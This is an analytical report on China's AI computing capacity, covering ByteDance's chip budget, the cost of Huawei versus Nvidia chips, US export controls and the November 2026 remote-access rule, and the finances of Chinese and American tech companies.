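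Software can greatly affect how fast the same hardware runs. Epoch AI cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Huawei could gain a lot by improving its software, and Chinese developers have a strong incentive to help.

Chinese companies' orders suggest that they value Nvidia's software highly. Rockweew (2026) reports in *Gigantes chinesas rejeitam Huawei e apostam US$ 35 bilhões em Nvidia* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards for $35 billion, or about $11,700 each. That is almost the same price as Huawei's 950PR, though the Nvidia card has less memory (84 gigabytes against 128) and slightly lower bandwidth. The companies also knew that Nvidia could deliver only 5–10% of the orders. Huawei's own shortages may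 partly explain the orders, but the companies probably wouldn't have ordered so many cards if the 950PR worked equally well for them.

Some equipment also sits idle because sites are unfinished or partly empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that companies had filled about 76% of the racks in the district around Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) reports that 13.6% of China's AI computing projects from the first three quarters of 2026 had begun operating, while 71.6% were still in planning or preparation. Much of the money announced for those projects will therefore produce no computing until 2027 or later.

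### What ByteDance's chip budget could buy

ByteDance's 85 billion yuan for AI processors is already the budget multiplied by the share spent on chips, so only the last three terms of the formula remain. The example below compares the H200 with the Ascend 950PR and includes the 950DT to show how much the choice of domestic chip matters. It makes these assumptions:

- ByteDance spends all 85 billion yuan on one type of chip, and pays for servers and networking from the rest of its budget.
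- The exchange rate is 7.04 yuan to the dollar, as in December 2025, so the budget is worth $12.1 billion.
- An H200 costs $20,000, a 950PR costs 80,000 yuan and a 950DT costs 250,000 yuan, with no bulk discounts.
- Speed is the maximum at 8-bit precision.
- Nvidia chips are in use 60% of the time. Ascend chips manage the equivalent of 50% because of their weaker software, which is a guess.

| Step | Nvidia H200 | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
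| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price in yuan | 141,000 | 80,000 | 250,000 |
| Number of chips | 604,000 | 1,062,000 | 340,000 |
| Maximum computing (H100 equivalents) | 604,000 | 537,000 | 172,000 |
| Share of time in use | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Computing in use (H100 equivalents) | 362,000 | 268,000 | 86,000 |

ByteDance would get about three-quarters as much computing from the 950PR as from the H200, and about a quarter as much from the 950DT. An American company could spend the same $12.1 billion on 302,000 B300s, which would provide about 453,000 H100 equivalents in use.

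Prices affect the result more than the guess about software. At January's price of 60,000 yuan, ByteDance could have bought a third more 950PRs, which would have provided almost as much computing in use as the H200s. The H200 could also cost more than $20,000. The US government takes a 25% cut of sales to China, and if Nvidia added this to the price, the budget would buy only 483,000 H200s. If the 85 billion yuan also had to cover complete servers, at $450,000 for eight H200s, it would buy about 215,000 chips.

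ByteDance could not have made any of these purchases in full. It had received only about 10,000 H200s by August 2026, and its budget, if spent entirely on either the 950PR or the 950DT, would buy more of that chip than Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

### Buildings and electricity

ChinaTalk estimated the cost of building a 400-megawatt data centre in each country and running it for three years. Construction costs about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the US. Industrial electricity costs about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the US. Staff and water are also cheaper in China, but they make little difference to the total.

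In the comparison, the American site uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which cost $2.6 million each. The Chinese site uses either H200 servers or Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips that costs about $8 million. A CloudMatrix has nearly twice the computing power of a GB200 rack but costs three times as much and uses four times the electricity.

| | US, GB200 | China, CloudMatrix | China, H200 |
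| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity for three years | $0.6 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Usable computing (thousand trillion calculations a second) | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Usable computing per $1 million | 24 | 18 | 14 |

The last row is calculated from the others. Based on ChinaTalk's figures, China would get 14 units of computing per $1 million with the H200, against 24 in the US. These figures don't support ChinaTalk's conclusion that the H200 would bring China close to the US in computing per dollar. They do support its other conclusion, that a Chinese data centre full of H200s could do nearly as much work as an American one of the same size.

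Although buildings and power are cheap in China, construction and electricity together cost about 16% more there than in the US for the same amount of computing. This is because the CloudMatrix site in the table costs 40% less to build than the American one but does only about half as much computing.

These figures are rough. The GB200 rack price used here is lower than most estimates. Bernstein's $3.4 million would reduce the American result from 24 to 21, which is still the highest of the three. The calculation also assumes that memory bandwidth limits every system, which favours the CloudMatrix, and Huawei's prices have risen since ChinaTalk made its estimate.

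Epoch AI's estimates for real sites also suggest that Chinese data centres get less computing per megawatt. Its researchers estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then estimate how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that ByteDance may use, though this is speculative. The site has an estimated 123,000 H100 equivalents and 221 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 560 H100 equivalents per megawatt. Huawei's Horinger site has about 480. A GB200 rack provides roughly 1,200, although that figure excludes the storage and ordinary servers that a whole site also needs.

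### Why gigawatts overstate China's AI compute

China looks much closer to the US in data-centre capacity than in computing. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put American capacity at 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and Chinese capacity at 28, according to Caixin Global. The IEA expects 100 gigawatts in the US and 67 in China by 2030. China's capacity would rise from 54% to 67% of the American figure, but the gap would widen from 24 gigawatts to 33.

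Other figures for China are similar. Goldman Sachs expected 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. ServerNews reports in *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) that SemiAnalysis, which assessed about a thousand data centres and 60 operators, found more than 24 gigawatts, with another 20 under construction. ByteDance used a fifth of the existing capacity, more than Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or Huawei.

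These totals cover all data centres, including those that store files, run websites and process payments. The AI portion is much smaller in China. Epoch AI's work implies that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If they were powered at the same rate as those at the two Inner Mongolian sites, 480 to 560 per megawatt, they would need about 4 gigawatts, or a seventh of the IEA's total for China.

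The AI share in the US is probably closer to two-fifths. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI data centres totalled about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. If the US had 72% of that power, matching its estimated share of AI computing, about 22 of its 52 gigawatts would be in AI data centres. Both estimates are approximate, but they differ greatly.

The same problem applies to ByteDance's leased capacity, which is a fifth of 24 gigawatts, or almost 5 gigawatts. If AI chips filled all of it as densely as at the Ulanqab site, ByteDance would have about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of China a few months earlier. Much of the space must therefore stand empty or hold ordinary servers, such as those that store and deliver Douyin videos.

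Power is also less of a constraint in China than in the US. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* reports that the Chinese investment bank CICC found that China was short of advanced chips while the US was concentrating on data centres and the energy to run them. Gigawatts therefore measure the resource that is less scarce in China.

### How much AI compute each country has

The newest national estimate comes from Epoch AI's explorer of AI chip imports, published in October 2026, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the US received 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022. China's share was about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, or about 14% of the US amount.

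Epoch AI also estimates which companies own the chips, using a method explained in *AI Chip Owners*. Its researchers estimate total sales from chipmakers' accounts and analysts' reports, then divide those sales among buyers using company disclosures and press reports. They run the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and report the middle result, with a range that covers 90% of the outcomes.

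| Owner or place | H100 equivalents | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World | About 20 million | End of 2025 |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About 14 million | End of 2025 |
| Google (Alphabet) | About 5 million | End of 2025 |
| China, including smuggled chips | About 2 million | End of 2025 |
| Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee | About 1.2 million | Late 2026 |
| Ulanqab site that ByteDance may use | 123,000 | October 2026 |
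| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | November 2026 |

Some of these totals are calculated from Epoch AI's percentages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says Google's 5 million is roughly a quarter of the world total, which is therefore about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* says the five American companies own 71% of the world total. Google's own TPU chips provide almost 4 million of its 5 million, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

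The figure for China is much less certain, mainly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the rest of the estimate is right, China's total could be from 1.6 million to 2.9 million, which is well below Google's even at the high end.

China's official count is similar but hard to interpret. Wu gives China's AI computing capacity in June 2026 as 2,185 exaFLOPS, up 177% in a year. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The total equals about 2.2 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit calculations, but only 1.1 million if they counted 8-bit ones.

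No comparable estimate covers ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent individually. The ownership data exclude computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. They cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so they omit chips from Cambricon and T-Head.

The end-of-2025 figures are already out of date because the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, Google's main chip supplier, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about as much as all of China had at the end of 2025.

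### Is the compute gap smaller than the spending gap?

Moody's expects Chinese companies to remain behind in capacity because they spend less, but notes that they can build each megawatt more cheaply, Caixin Global reports. The gap in capacity should therefore be smaller than the gap in spending, and it is when capacity is measured in gigawatts. By Moody's figures, Chinese companies will spend about 18% as much as their US peers in 2026, while China has 54% as much data-centre capacity as the US. Part of the difference between the two percentages arises because capacity includes ordinary data centres built over many years.

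The argument fails for AI compute if Chinese companies buy domestic chips. By ChinaTalk's figures, a CloudMatrix site provides about three-quarters as much computing per dollar as an American one. At that rate, spending 18% as much would buy only about 14% as much computing. Weaker software or buying the 950DT at its reported price would reduce this further.

China's stock of AI compute is 14% the size of the American stock. This matches that result but doesn't independently confirm it, because the stock reflects several years of spending, in which Chinese companies bought many Nvidia chips legally and smugglers brought in others. As Huawei's chips make up more of Chinese companies' purchases, the compute gap is likely to grow relative to the spending gap, unless Huawei's prices fall or its software improves quickly.

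## Which advanced chips can Chinese companies buy or rent?

As of early December 2026, US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and the Chinese government allows in only small batches of the older H200. Chinese companies can buy domestic chips freely, but factories can't make enough of them. Many companies rented Nvidia's best chips abroad until a US rule in November 2026 required a licence for large-scale rental. ByteDance may therefore be able to afford more AI chips than it can get.

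### Four years of export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls on chips. It issued its first broad limits on AI chips in October 2022 and added new rules a year later, including *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS said the aim was to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make its own for military advantage.

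In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, as described in Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs.

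| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Tighter versions of both |
| December 2024 | Wider controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | New checks for foundries, and a worldwide licensing system that the US never enforced |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to H200 sales to approved Chinese customers |
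| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access, and fewer options for Chinese chip designers |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes a clear but uneven long-term trend towards tighter controls. The H200 decision is the main exception.

### Who is blocking the H200?

A Chinese company needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments to import Nvidia's H200 chip. The US approves named customers and takes 25% of the sales. By May 2026 it had approved ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent can each buy up to 100,000 chips. If all ten companies have the same limit, they could buy 1 million in total.

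Beijing had not cleared any imports when Feng reported on ByteDance's budget in May. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then, the US was not the main obstacle. The number of licensed buyers was growing, according to Li (2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

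The first batches of Nvidia's H200 chips reached mainland China in August. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each. Beijing was issuing import licences case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

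Two people told Reuters in November that far more chips, about 600,000 H200s, were in storage outside the mainland, in Hong Kong. Their computing power equals that of 600,000 H100s, or about 30% of Epoch AI's estimate for all of China at the end of 2025. If Kessler's July statement was also accurate, nearly the whole stockpile arrived in less than four months.

Beijing has told companies they may ship H200s to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, but the city lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. An H200 can draw about 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need 420 megawatts for the chips alone. GPUs typically account for about 40% of a data centre's power, so the total would be around one gigawatt.

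### Why Beijing holds back chips that its companies want

Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200 chips, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

The Chinese government, however, worries about depending on American technology, and US policy gives it reason to. Washington barred sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, then allowed them, and could again cut off supply to companies that train their models on Nvidia chips.

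The Chinese government also wants customers for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and it will probably improve faster if large companies use it every day and report what fails. Each company would rather buy from Nvidia and let its competitors do that work. The government makes them share the work by limiting imports for everyone.

The policy makes some allowance for quality. In July, The Information reported that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals could be fewer than 200,000 chips. This division makes technical sense because training needs thousands of chips to work together reliably for weeks, while inference can run on smaller groups. Even 200,000 would be only a third of the reported stockpile, so the policy leaves a lot of computing power idle while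 Alibaba and Tencent say they are short of it.

### The Chinese alternatives

Huawei is the most important Chinese chip supplier, though its Ascend chips offer less computing per dollar than Nvidia's best. According to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), Huawei was Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2026 and will probably remain so in 2027. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in. ByteDance has long bought from Huawei and Cambricon.

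Alibaba is relying on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. The new generation will enter mass production in stages during 2027 and 2028, and Alibaba will be short of computing power until then, according to 凤凰网. T-Head has also filed confidentially to list its shares, which could help pay for expansion.

ByteDance plans to spend more on its own AI chips in 2027, but it has never publicly described its progress on them. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, reports that ByteDance is also developing a CPU and has used an early version since late 2025. The company aims to finish the next design by early 2027 and begin mass production in the second half of that year. Qualcomm, an American chip company, is helping to design the CPU and secure production capacity at a foundry.

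Chinese chipmakers do not publish how many AI chips they make. The most specific figures for 2026 are plans that Bloomberg reported in late 2025. Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon it assembles into chips. Cambricon aimed to make about 500,000 accelerators. A 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips, with the computing power of about 640,000 H100s. The H200s in Hong Kong would provide nearly as much. Google's main supplier shipped about three times as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

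These were targets, and actual output may have been lower. Reuters's sources said in December that Chinese production could not keep up with demand. There are three main bottlenecks:

- **Chinese foundries.** SMIC, China's leading foundry, has struggled to expand. US controls restrict its access to advanced chipmaking equipment.
- **Foreign foundries.** Chinese designers can also order from TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea, but the November rule made this harder. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders and is generally steering Chinese designers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are several generations old.
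- **High-bandwidth memory.** US controls have made this memory scarce and expensive in China, and a finished processor is of little use for training large models without it.

US rules restrict foreign foundries by presuming that an advanced chip they make is a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. The January 2025 rule gave foundries several ways to do so, and the November 2026 rule removes some of them for designers in countries such as China. The presumption covers advanced logic chips in general, so it could also affect ByteDance's CPU.

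### What has ByteDance ordered?

ByteDance does not announce its chip orders, so the list below comes from press reports and is probably incomplete.

| Supplier | Order or lease | What is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | H200 | About 10,000 received by August 2026, with US permission for up to 100,000 |
| Nvidia | RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that US rules allow | Part of a joint order for over 3 million with Alibaba and Tencent; Nvidia can deliver only 5–10% |
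| Huawei and Cambricon | AI accelerators | Continuing purchases; quantities unknown |
| Nscale, a British cloud company | Rented computing in Iceland and Norway | Part of about $3 billion of agreements with several Chinese companies |

The 10,000 H200s would have cost about $200 million at the price ByteDance expected, or less than 2% of its original 2026 budget for AI processors. Even if Nvidia delivered a tenth of the joint RTX order, the three companies would share only about 300,000 cards. ByteDance must therefore have spent most of its processor budget on Chinese chips or other Nvidia products, unless it could not spend the money.

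### Building and renting abroad

Chinese companies already needed a US licence to buy advanced chips before November 2026, wherever they planned to install them, but they did not need one to rent them. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not an export under its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia's newest chips, keep them outside China and rent them to a customer in Beijing, who received only the results.

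This became the usual way for Chinese developers to train their best models, mostly in Southeast Asian data centres.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). If Megaspeed did only that, it was using a gap in the rules that BIS had left open since 2009.

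ByteDance is also developing its own data centres with partners. Besides its projects in Thailand and Finland, it has a 300-megawatt data centre under construction at the port of Pecém in north-eastern Brazil. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says the company is considering a larger second phase and looking for developers to build it. Because the port's tax incentives are for data centres that serve customers abroad, ByteDance has held early talks about a separate site for Brazilian customers.

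That report appeared on 9 November. A week later, the US put Brazil on a list of five countries where buyers now need a licence for advanced chips.

### What the November 2026 rule says

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access to advanced chips. The bureau announced the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November.

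Under the broader restriction, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The restriction therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

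The other restriction requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on to China. American companies are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so it scores 16,000, and 750 of them reach the limit. About 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s, or roughly three full racks, would also reach it.

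This is a low limit for a company training large models. Tencent's agreement with Nscale covers about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Weigh Shifting Part of 2027 Nvidia-Related Spending* (2026). Indonesia is one of the five listed countries, and the agreement is at least 27 times the limit. ByteDance's leases in Iceland and Norway are outside the five countries, but the worldwide restriction still applies if the leases are large enough.

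Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together the computing in data centres that share work over a network, so a company can't avoid the limit simply by spreading its work across several buildings. The rule also applies when an operator changes customers. A data centre that bought its chips for a European client would need a licence before renting computing above the limit to a Chinese one.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in online shops. This could matter more to ByteDance than to almost any other company, because TikTok depends on such a system. The exception would not cover training Doubao or Seedance. It also seems to apply only to the worldwide restriction, so new advanced chips for Pecém would probably need a licence even if they served only TikTok.

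### What is still unsettled

Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That wording doesn't specify whether BIS would make them stop serving those customers or only stop them buying more chips. The threat may be enough to make operators comply if they expect to keep buying from Nvidia.

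The recommender exception raises a practical problem because the same GPU can rank videos or train a language model, and an outside operator may not be able to tell which job its customer is running. BIS will have to decide how much checking it expects operators to do.

The legality of past rentals is also in doubt. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable" claims about it, even though BIS's own opinions had treated remote access as outside its controls. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

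Enforcement may depend on politics as well as the rule's text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this before. BIS must now run a licensing system that other parts of the government designed, only months after its head was reportedly rushing H200 sales through.

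China's commerce ministry accused the US of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The warning came days before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). The H200 approval followed trade negotiations, so the new rule could also be negotiated. Pressure in Congress makes a concession harder, and further bills on chip controls are pending.

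### How the Chinese companies responded

In response to the rule, Alibaba lowered its cloud growth target to 30–45% and may scale back its 20-gigawatt target. It expects cloud growth to return to more than 50% in 2028, after T-Head's new chips arrive. The investment bank Mizuho also considers the setback temporary and says scarce computing could keep cloud prices high. Both forecasts of a recovery depend on T-Head finding enough factory capacity.

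Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned investors that the company's next model might be late and said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He is less concerned about inference, where Tencent now gets far more output from Chinese chips than it expected a year ago. 第一财经 reports that Lau expects every Chinese AI company to depend on domestic chips in the long run.

In early December, four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent may move up to half of its planned spending on buying and renting Nvidia hardware, or most of that spending if it loses access completely. None of the companies has decided how much to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly the US enforces the rule.

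Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. That is only about 12% of the 260 billion yuan of capex that its forecast implies, although it may also spend money on rented computing. The shift therefore affects Tencent's ability to train models more than it affects its total budget.

One of the sources also expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027, which seems to contradict the company's forecast that quarterly capex will stay near its peak. Both forecasts could be right if the source was counting prepayments, which were unusually high in the second and third quarters of 2026. Tencent told investors that these payments will shrink now that it has signed long-term contracts.

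Three sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Rhodium Group forecast in September, before the rule, that Chinese AI capex would grow 39% in 2027, but that figure may now be too high.

### The case for the controls

The old rules restricted where advanced chips were located but not who used them. BIS argues that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons, carry out cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. If that is a good reason to stop Chinese companies buying the chips, it applies equally to renting them, since a model trained in Malaysia works as well as one trained in Beijing.

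There is also evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers down. Lau told Tencent's investors about a delay and had little reason to invent one. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, has warned that losing overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. Another start-up, Z.AI, is late with its next flagship model, but this is weaker evidence because the report came within about two weeks of the rule and training runs fall behind schedule for many reasons.

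Export controls are more effective because Chinese chipmakers can't quickly replace the blocked chips. Money that a company moves from Nvidia to Huawei in 2027 may mostly push up the price of chips that Huawei would have sold anyway.

### The case against them

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the same computing power per gigawatt as the Ulanqab data centre that ByteDance may use, that would be about 840,000 H100 equivalents, which is within Epoch AI's wide range for smuggling. The export controls leak badly, although smuggled chips cost more and come without reliable support. Critics can cite the figure against the controls, but it could equally support stricter enforcement.

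The controls also burden countries and companies outside the dispute. Businesses in Malaysia or Brazil now need US permission to buy advanced chips for purposes unrelated to China, and Nscale's $3 billion of agreements with Chinese customers are under review.

Logan Wright, a partner at Rhodium Group, expects financing constraints to be "probably more decisive" than limits on chips in the long run, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). This is consistent with the evidence of short-term delays, since a company can be short of chips in 2027 and short of money later.

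The most serious objection to the export controls is that they help the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back, by giving it customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. This effect seems smaller than critics think, at least within China. When the US allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 there, Beijing kept most of the chips out, so Huawei and Cambricon would have had those customers anyway.

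The objection is stronger for rented computing. Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad on a large scale, and they began moving that spending to domestic suppliers only after the US intervened. Whether the spending leads to better Chinese chips will depend on SMIC's ability to expand and on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, both of which the US also restricts.

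## Can the companies afford this spending?

ByteDance could pay for its May 2026 plan of $30 billion out of profit, but it would have to borrow to spend $70 billion. Alibaba, Tencent, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash between July and September 2026 than their businesses brought in. All of them are profitable and can still borrow, so none is close to running out of money. China's smaller AI developers have far fewer financial resources.

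### ByteDance's budget and its profit

ByteDance earned a profit of about $50 billion in 2025, according to press reports. The Information reported that profit in the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, down by a single-digit percentage from a year earlier, although revenue rose around 30%. TechNode's *ByteDance's first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) gives the revenue as $120 billion. ByteDance therefore kept about 17% of its revenue as profit, down from 22–24% a year earlier.

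| ByteDance's 2026 budget | Share of 2025 profit | Share of 2026 profit at the first-half rate | Share of 2026 revenue at the first-half rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $23 billion | 46% | 58% | 10% |
| $30 billion | 60% | 75% | 13% |
| $70 billion | 140% | 175% | 29% |

The last two columns double the first-half results, which may understate the full year. The leaked figures imply that ByteDance made a profit of $20–22 billion in the first half of 2025 and $28–30 billion in the second. If 2026 follows the same pattern, it will again make close to $50 billion.

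Profit is only a rough guide to the cash a company can spend, partly because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years. If ByteDance bought $30 billion of servers and depreciated them evenly over six years, they would reduce its profit by only $5 billion a year. Profit can also understate the cash available, because it still includes depreciation on equipment that ByteDance paid for in earlier years.

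Other gaps between profit and cash can be even larger. Tencent made a profit of 63.6 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, but its operations brought in only 2.6 billion yuan of cash after its prepayments for computing. Alibaba's profit reportedly tripled to 64.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, mainly because its shareholdings in other companies had risen in value. Alibaba can't buy servers with those gains unless it sells the shares. Nobody outside ByteDance knows how much of its profit comes from such gains.

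### ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance had lined up a loan of $29.6 billion, about as much as its whole May budget. ByteDance had asked for $20 billion but raised the amount after banks offered more than $30 billion, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026). ByteDance can extend the three-year loan to five years. A person close to the company confirmed the deal on 6 September, although the banks had not yet finished signing, according to *字节跳动获得296亿美元贷款* (财新网, 2026).

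ByteDance will pay 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate for overnight dollar loans, down from 0.85 points on its previous offshore loan. This saves about $50 million a year, which is small for a company of its size, but banks don't usually charge a borrower less if they think it is overspending.

The loan is also weak evidence that ByteDance will choose the $70 billion budget it was considering over a $30 billion one. A company with $40–50 billion of yearly profit would have little need to borrow $29.6 billion for a $30 billion budget. If ByteDance repeats its first-half profit in the second half, the year's profit and the loan will total $69.6 billion, almost exactly the higher budget. But the loan is for "general corporate purposes", according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026), and ByteDance could use some of it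 to repay the $10.8 billion it borrowed in 2024 or to build in 2027.

ByteDance might spend $100 billion in 2027, twice its 2025 profit. To pay for that, it would need either much higher profits or another very large loan.

### Alibaba and Tencent are using up cash

Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion) in the September quarter. *阿里Q2营收同比增9%略超预期* (李, 2026) reports minus 44.7 billion yuan for the June quarter. The company therefore used about 79 billion yuan in six months.

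In August, Alibaba sold HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of new shares and promised to spend all the proceeds on AI, mostly infrastructure. The sale raised nearly 70 billion yuan, which would cover less than six months of cash outflow at the recent rate. The sale left existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, and 财新网 reported that the share price fell by more than 8% on news of the plan.

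Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan (about $10.3 billion) in the September quarter because it prepaid for computing. The company had long held more cash than debt, but its net cash of 58.2 billion yuan at the end of June became net debt of 13.7 billion yuan by the end of September, according to 虎嗅网's *买算力烧穿现金流，腾讯这次真急了* (2026). Its net cash position fell by 160.6 billion yuan over two quarters.

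Tencent can still carry far more debt. Its net debt is about a fifth of one quarter's profit. If it kept using up 69 billion yuan every quarter until the end of 2027 and borrowed all of it, net debt would reach about 360 billion yuan, or a year and a half of profit at the 2026 rate. At 2.8%, the median rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans in 2025, interest would be about 10 billion yuan a year, or 4% of profit. Tencent expects its prepayments to shrink, so it should need to borrow less than this.

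Shareholders may object long before lenders do. Tencent's share price fell by about 40% between January and mid-November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (2026). If Tencent issued shares to raise money, as Alibaba did, it would need to issue about two-thirds more than in January to raise the same amount. It could also sell some of its stakes in other companies.

### The US companies are borrowing too

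Fitzgerald calculates that the four US companies generated $62.4 billion of free cash flow in the 12 months to September 2026, 70% less than in the previous 12 months. Three months earlier, the 12-month total was $150.6 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, so Microsoft was the only one of the four that still covered its capital spending.

The US companies have filled the gap mainly with long-term bonds. According to Rhodium Group, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised $163 billion from debt, after repayments, in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. The first-half total is more than Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in all of 2026.

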